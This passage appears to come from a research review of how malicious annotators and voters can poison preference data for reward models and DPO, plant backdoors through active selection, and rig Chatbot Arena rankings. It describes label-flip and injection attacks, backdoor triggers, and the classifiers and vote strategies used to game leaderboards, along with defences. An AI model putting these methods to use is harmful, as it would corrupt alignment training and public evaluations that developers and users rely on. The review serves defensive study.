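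A version of the rule that needs less computation did much worse than random sampling on a larger dataset. Maystre and Grossglauser fitted scores to 6,120 animated GIFs, which people had compared by how well they expressed happiness, and then generated new answers from those scores. In each round, the simplified rule compared every GIF with its two closest neighbours in the current ranking. After a million comparisons, its displacement was more than five times that of random sampling. Comparing only neighbours presumably gives poor estimates of the distance between far-apart parts of the ranking, much as uncertainty sampling neglected medicine and tax in the ten-pair example.

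#### Sorting as a selection rule

Maystre and Grossglauser's own method repeatedly runs an ordinary sorting algorithm, using people's answers as the comparisons, and then fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the answers. A sort such as Quicksort picks a random item as the pivot, compares every other item with it to form a lower and an upper group, and repeats the process within each group. Items that keep landing in the same group are compared with items closer and closer to them in rank, so the method collects more labels on close pairs without estimating uncertainty.

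On the GIFs, the sorting algorithm Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random sampling to reach the same displacement, so g was about 2. On the sushi data, it did as well as two Bayesian methods, which track a probability distribution over the scores. Sorting takes almost no computing time, while the Bayesian methods took several hours to choose 10,000 pairs.

One of those Bayesian rules comes from a 2013 paper on ranking with crowdsourced labels. Maystre and Grossglauser fitted a single set of scores to everyone's answers, without allowing for differences in annotators' reliability, so their test doesn't show how such a rule performs when annotators lie.

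A proven bound for Quicksort also applies to malicious labels, because it doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong. The displacement after one complete sort is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of the difference in rank between the two items compared. A false answer about neighbours adds at most 2, while one about the items ranked 10th and 90th adds at most 160.

Under this bound, an attacker does the most damage by lying about obvious cases, but a quality check is most likely to catch those lies. The bound is only a partial guarantee for the paper's practical method, which discards the sorted order and fits scores to the answers. The paper didn't test that method with deliberate lies.

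#### Wrong labels in real preference data

There is direct evidence of exposure in human-labelled datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that sends hard-to-annotate pairs to people and leaves the others to a model. It reports that the wrong labels in two public datasets, TL;DR (summary comparisons) and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, are mixed in with the hard pairs that the method prioritizes. Wrong human labels are then more likely to carry over into later rounds of training.

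To reduce label noise, the paper flipped every label that contradicted the model's prediction, which was 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Language models trained on the resulting labels improved more than models trained on the originals, so the flips probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. All the paper's experiments use these new labels as the truth, so they measure how well its selection works after much of the noise has been removed.

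Flipping could also help against malicious labels if the model is already good. But if an attacker has distorted the model early on, flipping would overrule the honest annotators who disagree with the model.

### Planted items at the decision boundary

An attacker can also exploit active selection without falsifying any labels, by adding items that the learner will select for labelling. In a 2014 study, this attack seemed to need an annotator who mislabelled the added items. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore tested whether it would work with correct labels, using a classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 6s.

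The learner started with 10 labelled images and a pool of 190 unlabelled ones. Each round, the attacker added one image that lay exactly on the model's current boundary and looked least useful for training. The learner then chose one image to label, and a model trained on the full dataset supplied the label.

Uncertainty sampling chose the planted image every time, so the attack controlled all of its new labels. Random sampling would choose only about one planted image in the first 20 rounds, because each round adds just one to a pool of about 190. The attack would then control about 5% of the new labels.

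| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best | Worst |
| Random sampling | Poor | Good |
| Expected utility | Fast at first, then stalls | Fast at first, then stalls |
| Mixture of uncertainty sampling and expected utility | Good | Good, and better with more expected utility |

The expected-utility rule uses the current model's predictions to pick the image whose label should improve the retrained model most. It resists the attack because the attacker chooses images that score badly on this measure. But it stalls because it picks too many images from one class.

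The mixture picks by expected utility with probability p and by uncertainty sampling otherwise. Miller and colleagues tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75. All the mixtures did about equally well without the attack, but a higher p was better under it. At p = 0.75, uncertainty sampling makes only a quarter of the choices, so roughly a quarter of the new labels should go to the planted images.

They also allow random sampling in place of expected utility in the mixture, but all the mixtures in their results use expected utility. Mixing in random sampling should limit the planted share in the same way, and it takes much less computation. It's less clear how much of the honest saving would remain, since random sampling alone did poorly when there was no attack.

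The attack did less lasting harm on simple two-dimensional data. It made uncertainty sampling less accurate for about the first 15 labels, but the model then recovered, because correct labels near a nearly correct boundary are useful even if an attacker planted the items. On the digits, recovery took much longer. Miller and colleagues expect that mislabelling would make the harm permanent, which is a concern for preference learning if the same person can plant a pair and then label it.

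All of this depends on a small experiment with 10 runs per condition, in which the attacker knows the labelled data, the pool and the model's boundary. Some of the planted images look like a 5 and a 6 on top of each other, and a human annotator might refuse to label them. A developer can let annotators skip such pairs and then review the skipped pairs.

### Attacks aimed at the selection rule

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested planted images on larger image classifiers. The attacker tries to install a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern appears in an image. The planted images carry the pattern and have correct labels, and the attacker adjusts them to make the model unsure about them. In the worst case, the backdoor worked on 94% of test images, although only 0.5% to 1% of the pool was malicious.

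The next table covers CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs, with 0.5% of the pool planted. The learner labelled 10% of the pool in total. The third column is calculated from the second.

| How the learner chose images | Planted images that it labelled | Planted share of all its new labels | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Margin | 36% | 1.8% | 30% |
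| Entropy | 89% | 4.5% | 44% |
| Least confidence | 96% | 4.8% | 48% |
| Every planted image labelled at the start | 100% | 5.0% | 46% |

Margin, entropy and least confidence are three versions of uncertainty sampling. With ten possible labels, as here, they can choose different examples. In a preference comparison with two possible answers, all three choose the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, so there is no way to tell which of the three figures would apply.

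Attack success rises with the share of labels that are planted. When Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to label every planted image at the start, the attack worked about as well as it did under the entropy and least-confidence rules. Exposure seems to account for most of the damage, as it may have in Uy's experiment with tumour data.

These results allow a rough estimate of the amplification factor. About 10% success is possible without any backdoor, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's chosen class, which is one of ten. The attack raised success above that baseline by about 6 points under random sampling and by 20 to 38 points under the three uncertainty rules, so the same malicious share of the pool had roughly three to six times the effect under those rules. The estimate comes from planted images rather than false preference labels, so it only hints at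 what a malicious annotator could achieve.

The attack left the model's accuracy on ordinary images unchanged, so a developer who watched only accuracy wouldn't have noticed it.

The attack needed access to the learner's current model. When the attacker prepared the images with a different model, the learner chose them no more often than random sampling would, and attack success fell to the random-sampling level. Different models are uncertain about different images, even when they are equally accurate. Keeping the current reward model private therefore removes much of this threat.

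Keeping the model private may help less against a malicious annotator. Under uncertainty sampling, the learner sends annotators the pairs its model is unsure about, so an annotator can infer that the model is probably undecided on any pair they receive, and can find the sensitive pairs without access to the model. Under random sampling, the annotator would have to guess which pairs matter, and a single false label would change little on most of the pairs they received.

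### Malicious annotators in preference learning

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare active and random selection of preference pairs when some annotators are malicious. In the nearest work, Di and colleagues simulated several kinds of false feedback and found that RCDB did better than other algorithms for duelling bandits. Those algorithms also choose their own pairs, so the result doesn't show whether random sampling would have been safer.

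Research on attacks against preference data tends to focus on the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews this work and divides it by whether the attack targets a fixed dataset or online training, in which labels keep arriving as the model learns. It also proposes a version of DPO that withstands a limited number of flipped labels. A developer could combine such a method with active or random sampling, but it is still unclear how much extra protection an active learner would need.

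The missing experiment wouldn't be expensive, because Melo and colleagues' pool of Reddit comparisons already has human labels. A researcher could assign the labels to simulated annotators, make some of them malicious and run each selection rule on the result. The malicious annotators should include some who lie about everything, some who lie only on close pairs and some who lie only about one topic, because these groups would differ in how they affect exposure to malicious labels and the location of those labels.

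Comparing each run with one on the honest labels would then give the amplification factor. The test would be worth repeating at several budgets, because uncertainty sampling moves towards near-ties as labelling continues. It would also be worth repeating with the false labels concentrated in the first few batches, where the proofs suggest an active learner is most vulnerable.

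## Poisoning experiments on preference data collected without active selection

A developer deciding whether to use active selection also needs to know how much damage malicious labelers can do when pairs are sampled at random. Researchers have measured this by data poisoning. They falsify part of a finished preference dataset and compare a model trained on it with one trained on the original.

### Small shares of false labels and narrow goals

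Wu and colleagues studied attackers who want to make one kind of outcome score higher or lower than all others. A seller might promote a product, or someone might try to keep vaccine information out of a chatbot's answers. The attacker succeeds to the extent that the poisoned reward model scores the target above randomly drawn alternatives, or below them if the goal is demotion.

The experiments covered four settings: harmlessness labels for a 7-billion-parameter language model, simulated robots, Atari games, and Amazon product ratings turned into comparisons. In many cases, flipping 1% to 10% of the labels brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. For the harmlessness labels, 0.3% was enough. That dataset has 30,000 pairs, so the attack took roughly 90 false labels, for which a developer would have paid $117 at $1.30 each. The language-model experiment was run only once because it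 required so much computation, so the 0.3% figure is less certain than the others, which rest on five runs.

The attacker chose all of these labels. A simple method, which falsifies labels on the pairs most similar to the target, often did as well as more elaborate ones. None of the defences tested worked consistently; other researchers had designed them for other kinds of poisoning. In the language-model test, the attack stayed almost fully effective against each of them.

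RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), flips selected preference labels so that the language model writes longer answers, which take more computation to generate. It does this without hurting the model's safety training. A second version lengthens answers only when a question contains a trigger word. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the flips in this kind of attack as relatively rare.

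Other attackers add poisoned pairs instead of flipping existing labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) made a language model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone by adding pairs amounting to 1% to 5% of the original data. PoisonBench, a 2024 test suite by Fu and colleagues, covers attacks that insert specific content, such as a brand name, and attacks that make the model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appears. Abbas and colleagues report that the effect was roughly log-linear in the share of poisoned data. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 5% to 10%, and the first few poisoned pairs do the most harm.

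These injection attacks need more control over the data than a malicious annotator usually has. An annotator who only chooses between answers can't write those answers or put a trigger in the prompt.

### Finding the cheapest set of false labels

The number of flips an attack needs depends on which labels the attacker picks. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that an attacker can often get the same reward model with fewer flips by choosing different labels.

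Their method uses the fact that many different sets of false labels can have the same effect on the reward model. If the features are fixed, a linear reward model with three features depends on the labels only through three weighted totals, however many labels there are. The attacker can therefore choose the smallest set of false labels that produces the desired totals. In the earlier ten-pair table, the answers in pair 6 differ about 3.5 times as much in the cooking feature as those in pair 4, so a false label on pair 6 moves the cooking total about 3.5 times as far as one on pair 4.

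The saving was largest when the model had few features relative to the number of labels. Active selection reduces the number of labels, so it may leave an attacker less redundancy to exploit. In this respect, a small, well-chosen dataset could be harder to attack than a large random one, although the attacker also has fewer honest labels to outweigh.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the fewest label flips that would make DPO training end at a model of the attacker's choice. They assume a log-linear policy, which means that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Flipping a label then shifts the model by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far, so the attacker has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the right total.

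This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their two methods worked better or worse on Reddit preference data depending on how the pairs' feature differences were arranged. They also derived a test that can sometimes prove that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed. A developer could run such a test on a random sample, at least for a linear model and a particular target the developer fears.

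### Chosen flips against random flips

To measure the effect of choosing which labels to flip, we need to compare the same number of flips made in different ways. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published by the same three researchers in October 2026, makes this comparison.

They used 160,000 pairs from the same Reddit data and flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%. They call this a severe stress test and not an estimate of how common malicious labels are. They flipped the labels in three ways:

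- at random
- on the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features
- on pairs chosen to push the model in the opposite direction from the one the honest labels would have taken it

They then gave each trained model 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate answers each, and measured the KL divergence between its probabilities for those answers and those of a model trained on honest labels. KL divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly.

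| Labels flipped | Divergence | Divergence relative to random | Estimated distance relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs whose answers differ most | 0.155 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Chosen to reach a target | 0.289 | 7.0 | 2.7 |

The last column roughly converts each ratio of KL divergences into a ratio of distances, because the amplification factor, a, describes how far the model moves. KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the distance between two models when they are close, so I take the square root of each ratio. The conversion seems reasonable but not exact. For the two chosen attacks, the square-root rule predicts a ratio of 1.4, while the measured distances in the model's weights were 25.2 and 30.7, a ratio of 1.2.

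Choosing the labels therefore changed the divergence by a factor of about 4 to 7, or the distance by a factor of 2 to 3. This is the best available measure of the effect of targeting, but it comes from one dataset and a linear model, and the attacks with chosen labels weren't repeated with different data.

Part of the gap also comes from how the experiment represented the text. In 35,256 pairs (22% of the total), the two answers had identical features, so flipping the label did nothing. This probably happened because the feature extractor read at most 256 tokens of the prompt and answer combined, so a long prompt left no room for the answer. A random attacker wastes flips on these pairs, which a careful attacker avoids.

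However, the gap is probably wider when there are fewer false labels. An attacker who flips only 1% of the data can choose the most effective pairs, while flipping 30% means including many mediocre ones. If the pairs' effects in the attacker's favour follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average effect of the best 1% is 2.3 times that of the best 30%. The 0.3% attack by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, although their goal was also much narrower.

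### What a malicious annotator can see

The attackers in these experiments usually search the whole dataset before deciding which labels to falsify. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but still assume the attacker has access to every labelled pair. Some attack methods also need a reward model already trained on the honest labels.

A real annotator sees only the pairs that the developer assigns. Suppose 900 of 30,000 pairs are relevant to the attacker's target, and the attack needs 90 false labels among them. An attacker with access to the whole dataset would falsify only those 90 labels, or 0.3% of the total. If the developer assigns pairs at random, only 3% of the pairs a malicious annotator receives are relevant, so the attacker's accounts would have to label about 3,000 pairs, or 10% of the whole project, to reach 90 relevant ones. The attacker also couldn't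 choose the 90 most effective pairs.

The percentages in poisoning studies can be far lower than the share of annotators an attacker needs when tasks are assigned at random. This protection disappears if annotators can skip tasks or pick their own.

Even when pairs are assigned at random, an annotator can still choose which answer to falsely favor. Careless mistakes on a close question fall on both sides and partly cancel, but a malicious annotator can favor the same side every time. For a single pair, the table compares flipping 10% of labels at random with having 10% of annotators always choose the weaker answer.

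| Honest preference | Shift in score gap, random flips | Shift in score gap, consistent lies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| 60–40 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 75–25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 90–10 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

Consistent lies shift the score gap several times as much as flipping the same share of labels at random on near-ties, but only slightly more on very lopsided pairs, because nearly every honest label on those pairs already favours one side. An experiment with random errors, like Uy's, may therefore approximate the effect of malicious labels on lopsided pairs but underestimate it on near-ties.

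Active selection may restore some of the advantage an attacker loses under random assignment, because the learner finds pairs that the attacker would otherwise have to search for. A learner that favours near-ties also sends out more of the pairs on which consistent lying does the most harm compared with random error.

The share of malicious labels doesn't rise on the selected pairs, because honest annotators label more of them too. The attacker gains because fewer false labels are wasted. This matters most to an attacker who can submit only a few, perhaps because too many would fail a quality check.

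Based on the measured distance ratios, a seems to be between 1 and 3 if active selection restores much of the attacker's advantage. This is a guess from fixed data, in which the honest labels stay the same whatever the attacker does. In active learning, false labels can also change which pairs the learner asks to have labeled next, as in the attack on RobustCAL.

### Why one proof says an attacker needs many poisoned pairs

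The small percentages in these experiments seem to conflict with a theorem by Nika and colleagues (2025). As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add to mislead offline training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Both can be true. A number that grows in proportion to the dataset is a constant share of it, and the experiments also report shares. Proportional growth doesn't determine whether that share is 1% or 30%.

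Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs, which leads to much the same conclusion. They add up the pull that all the honest labels would exert on a model already at the attacker's target. The number of flips must be at least this total divided by 2β, where β is DPO's temperature, not the malicious share. If the temperature is 1 and the average pull per label is 0.1, the total for 10,000 labels is 1,000, so the attacker needs at least 500 flips, or 5%. With 100,000 labels the minimum is 5,000 flips, which is still 5%.

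The breadth of the attacker's goal also matters. Reversing everything a model learns takes a large share of the labels, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker only had to raise the score of one kind of outcome. In a smaller test in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the attacker tried to make the model learn the opposite of what the honest labels taught. About 70% of the honest labels' pull at the target remained with 5% of labels flipped, and 10% to 17% remained with 30% flipped.

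Adding a pair is also usually weaker than flipping one with the same features, because a flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. In log-linear DPO, the push from a flip is constant, while the push from an added pair shrinks as the model comes to agree with its label. The added pair's push is half as strong as a flip's when the model gives that label a probability of 0.5, and a tenth as strong at 0.9. However, someone who adds pairs can write them to have unusually large feature differences, so adding pairs isn't always weaker.

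The label budget therefore matters even without active selection when the attacker has a fixed number of false labels. If an attack requires 5% of the labels to be false, cutting the dataset from 10,000 labels to 2,500 lowers the number of false labels needed from 500 to 125.

### Training that allows for flipped labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* also proposes a defence in which the developer chooses K, the largest number of flips to guard against, and removes the K pairs whose labels would have the most effect if flipped. The method doesn't try to identify false labels. A pair's possible effect depends only on how much its answers differ, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

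If at most K labels are false, the trained model is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the one that honest labels would have produced, however long training lasts. This holds for any choice of labels, even by an attacker who knows the defence. K can be any number smaller than the dataset size, but the bound weakens as K grows. The guarantee applies only to log-linear policies and requires training to stay within a bounded region.

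The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is safer than ordinary DPO. K flips can change the average push on an ordinary DPO model by at most the sum of the K largest effects divided by the number of labels. The explicit bound for trimming contains the same sum plus two more terms, so it is never smaller than the bound for ordinary DPO. The researchers note that their theorem doesn't rank methods, so the case for trimming depends on the experiments.

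Here are the divergences from the honest model for the 160,000-pair dataset, with 30% of labels flipped except in the first column of results:

| Training method | No false labels, none expected | Random flips | Pairs that differ most | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
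| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random errors is the best method against random flips but the worst against flips chosen by an attacker. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the average influence of the labels shrinks to 40% of what it would be without flips, because each flipped label cancels an honest one. The correction compensates by multiplying the influence of every label by 2.5. When an attacker has chosen the flips, this also amplifies the malicious labels. A developer who assumes that wrong labels are honest mistakes could therefore make a deliberate attack much worse.

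Trimming worked very well against the attack on the pairs that differ most, because it removed exactly the labels that the attacker had flipped. Against the aimed attack, it was worse than doing nothing. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many honest labels. Adding the penalty helped, but it makes the model learn less even when every label is honest.

At smaller shares, the defence often isn't worth using. The next table covers three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each, all under the aimed attack. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary DPO and the second for trimming with the penalty. The test used only two candidate answers per prompt, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.

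| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences | 0.015; 0.030 | 0.035; 0.034 | 0.076; 0.038 | 0.110; 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015; 0.039 | 0.034; 0.048 | 0.083; 0.066 | 0.120; 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010; 0.024 | 0.024; 0.027 | 0.049; 0.029 | 0.071; 0.030 |

With 5% of labels malicious, ordinary DPO stayed closer to the honest model than the defence did on all three datasets. The defence did about as well or worse at 10%, and clearly better at 20% and above. A developer who samples at random and expects fewer than one label in ten to be malicious would probably do better without the defence by this measure. An attacker with a narrow goal could still do serious harm without moving the whole model far, and these tests wouldn't detect that.

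The developer also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, trimming removes useful labels. Removing 48,000 pairs from an honest dataset produced a divergence of 0.018, almost half the divergence that random flips caused in ordinary DPO.

Trimming would probably do more harm after active selection, because it removes the pairs whose answers differ most. Optimal design often selects those pairs because they are the most informative, so a developer who used both methods could end up paying for those labels and then discarding them.

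## Observations from deployed voting and annotation systems

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Its operators fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publish a ranking. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena (2026) claims more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

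The site provides the best documented case of a matching rule that has to withstand malicious voters. Its operators have described how they match models, and several research groups have used the public votes to work out how an attacker could rig the ranking. It isn't quite a labelling project, because its basic model stores one score per language model and ignores the text, and its voters are unpaid and write their own prompts.

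### How the operators match models

Chatbot Arena's operators at first matched models of similar strength more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) explains that these battles have more uncertain results, so concentrating votes on them gives a stable ranking sooner. The operators then developed a formal rule that samples each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around the pair's win rate. This favours pairs with few votes. If two pairs' results vary equally, a pair with 100 votes comes up about eight times as often as a pair with 400.

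To measure the saving, they fitted scores to about 214,000 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores.

| Quantity to estimate | Votes, random matching | Votes, active rule | Saving factor g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of every pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 1.5 |
| Score of every model, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 1.05 |

Active selection saved only about 5% of the votes needed for the site's main purpose, ranking models, which depends on their scores. The saving was probably small because a model's score combines evidence from all its battles, so a pair with few votes matters little when both models have faced many other opponents.

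Some pairs still come up more often than others, so the operators give each vote a weight that falls as its pair becomes more common. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that a July 2025 improvement to this weighting widened the confidence intervals. With such weights, a false vote on a rarely shown pair counts for more than one on a common pair.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, public models are typically drawn with equal probability, with extra draws for new and leading models. The current policy doesn't mention uncertainty about pairs. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) gives two reasons for the extra draws. Visitors want to try the best and newest models, and a new model needs votes quickly before its score settles. Drawing new models more often for the second reason is a form of active selection, since their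 scores are the least certain on the list.

The extra draws have caused a dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 2 million battles and 243 models, concludes that a handful of providers had disproportionate access to data and testing. On his blog, Simon Willison quotes its account of an open-weight model that seemed to come up notably less often than proprietary ones. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it favours the best models whoever makes them, and that the biggest labs often have several.

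### A new model is easy to find

Zhao, Rush and Goyal report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that they sent 100 automated queries to the live site in October 2024. They got past its bot detection and voted "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, released two days later, together produced 20% of the answers, so each appeared in up to 20 of the 100 battles. If the site had drawn uniformly from 190 models, each would have appeared in about one.

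This is a small sample from a single day, but it suggests that an attacker promoting a new model could find it perhaps twenty times as fast as one promoting an old model. Honest visitors also see the new model more often, so this faster access alone doesn't raise the malicious share of its votes. The danger is greater while a model has few votes. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, and 100 false votes would be 10% of those, compared with 0.2% of the roughly 48,000 that one leading model had in a 2025 simulation.

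Zhao and colleagues also simulated attacks on 55,000 public votes. When attackers cast 10% of the votes and always backed the target model, all three models tested rose at least four places in the ranking. They consider a 10% share realistic for a new model because the system draws new models more often.

### A thousand votes and the queries behind them

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that about a thousand votes could change a leaderboard's ranking. They worked with the leaderboard's developers and tested the attack only in an offline simulation.

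The attacker first has to find out which model wrote each answer. Asking "Who are you?" works well, but the site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. Huang and colleagues instead sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With the best prompts, the classifier recognised the target model more than 95% of the time.

They then added a simulated attacker to about 1.7 million historical votes. The attacker sends queries, votes for the target whenever the classifier detects it, and otherwise abstains. The simulation allowed for 5% errors by the classifier and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 queries. Huang and colleagues report votes and queries separately:

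| Starting place | Target place | False votes | Queries sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129 | 128 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

In most cases, the attacker sends about 65 queries for each vote on the target model, because each of the 129 models appears in about 1.6% of battles. Low-ranked models needed about 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones to rise a few places, usually because they had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

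Random matching greatly slows an attacker who votes only when a chosen target appears, but it doesn't weaken the false votes. Suppose such an attacker sends 1% of all queries. They cast about 1% of the votes on the target but less than 0.02% of all votes on the site, a targeting factor of about 65. An operator who looked only at the overall share of suspicious votes would see almost no sign of the attack.

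### Voting on every battle

An attacker can raise a target model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. Suppose models A and B have split 100 battles evenly. A has won 60 of its 100 battles against a weaker model, C, and B has won 62 of its 100. B ranks above A because their only difference is how they do against C. If the attacker casts four false votes for C over B, B's record against C falls to 62 out of 104, or 59.6%, and A moves ahead.

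In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that identifies both models in every battle and casts whichever vote helps the target model most. They point out that an attacker who votes only in the target's own battles may need more than 10,000 queries to gain one place, because the site has over 190 models and a given model appears in only about 1% of battles.

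Min and colleagues state in their abstract that hundreds of false votes are enough to raise a model's rank. Their main tests used 20,000, a little over 1% of the historical votes. In these tests, waiting for the target gained about 4 places on average, while voting on every battle gained about 10. Voting on every battle therefore took roughly 2,000 queries per place, compared with 5,000 for waiting. This advantage is real but much smaller than the difference between 10,000 and hundreds.

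Voting on every battle had the clearest advantage over waiting for the target when the target was rarely drawn. When the simulated site never drew the target, waiting gained nothing, while voting on every battle still gained five or six places. Min and colleagues varied the target's chance of being drawn only between zero and the uniform rate, so they didn't test the extra draws that new models get.

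Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found a version of the attack that needs much less skill. The attacker only has to recognise the target model, voting for it when it appears and for the worse answer otherwise. Adding up to 10,000 false votes to 100,000 public ones moved models up by as many as 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds for Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 false votes. So a large vote count, like a large label budget, helps only if the number of false votes doesn't grow with it.

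Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move up, since a small increase in score carries them past several others. This is the near-tie problem applied to a ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an extreme case in which researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed which model ranked first by removing 0.003% of the ratings.

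How far observations from Arena carry over to reward models probably depends on how closely the comparisons are linked. Arena estimates a couple of hundred scores jointly from millions of votes, so every battle affects every score. A reward model links answers only when they share features. Random sampling should therefore dilute an attacker's labels well when topics share few features, and poorly when the attacker's target depends on features that appear in most pairs, such as length or politeness.

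### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without any false votes. They found the language in which the target model did best and added battles in that language, copying the results from real ones. Adding Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. In some cases, 500 added prompts were enough to change a model's rank.

This attack works because voters choose the prompts and every vote counts towards the same score. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight, which is stratification applied after voting. This stops an attacker from flooding the ranking with one kind of prompt. But if Hungarian had the same weight as English, each of its few votes would count for far more, and an attacker could take over the group with few votes. Groups need to be large enough to prevent this, or operators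 need to cap the weight of small ones.

A developer who writes the prompts doesn't have this problem. One who takes prompts from users does, even if every annotator is honest.

### What the operators do about it

LMArena has long used bot detection, limits on votes from each internet address, and a filter for answers that reveal a model's name. Huang and colleagues report that the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Since July 2025, the site has also limited how many votes it counts from the most frequently repeated prompts, and it discards votes on prompts meant to reveal a model's identity.

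Chiang and colleagues also test whether a visitor's votes match other people's past votes on the same pairs of models. They check at five random moments during the first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks. They tried the test on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 anomalous ones, such as people who typed "hi" 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 visitors, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 anomalous visitors.

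In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a similar test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. The researchers suggest publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking so that people who copy it stand out. More inaccuracy makes detection easier but the published ranking less useful.

Raising the attacker's costs may work better. Without any defences, the main expense is the classifier, at about $440. If the site accepted each prompt only once, the attacker would need a new classifier for every query, at about $2.20 each. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would then cost about $450,000, and moving it up one place about $40,000. The company that owns the target model can avoid most of this cost by recording everything the model writes and looking up the answers it sees on the site.

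Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% predicted chance of winning. Rigging votes on every battle still moved the target model up six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter removes implausible votes but lets through false votes in battles between closely matched models.

### How many votes are malicious?

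Nobody seems to know how many votes in deployed systems are malicious. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that they weren't aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. That is weak evidence that voters are honest, because Zhao and colleagues had gotten 100 automated votes through a few months earlier.

The published figures mostly measure something else:

| Source | What it measured | Result | Likely explanation |
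|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Votes that the site drops because their prompts are too common | About 10% | Automation, habit, popular test questions |
| LMArena | Votes on prompts that ask which model is answering | Under 4% | Mostly curiosity, perhaps some rigging |
| Chiang and colleagues | How much less visitors agree with experts than experts agree with each other | 5 to 10 points | Mistakes and missed factual errors |
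| Zhao and colleagues | Share of visitors who vote carelessly | No estimate possible | No data on why visitors vote |

Chiang and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of the share of careless votes. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a weaker model in 81% of battles, while two experts preferred it in 87% and 89% of the same battles. If the whole gap came from careless visitors voting at random, they would have cast about 18% of the votes. The same calculation for another weaker model gives 27%. Both estimates rest on small samples and are probably too high, since some visitors value different things from the experts.

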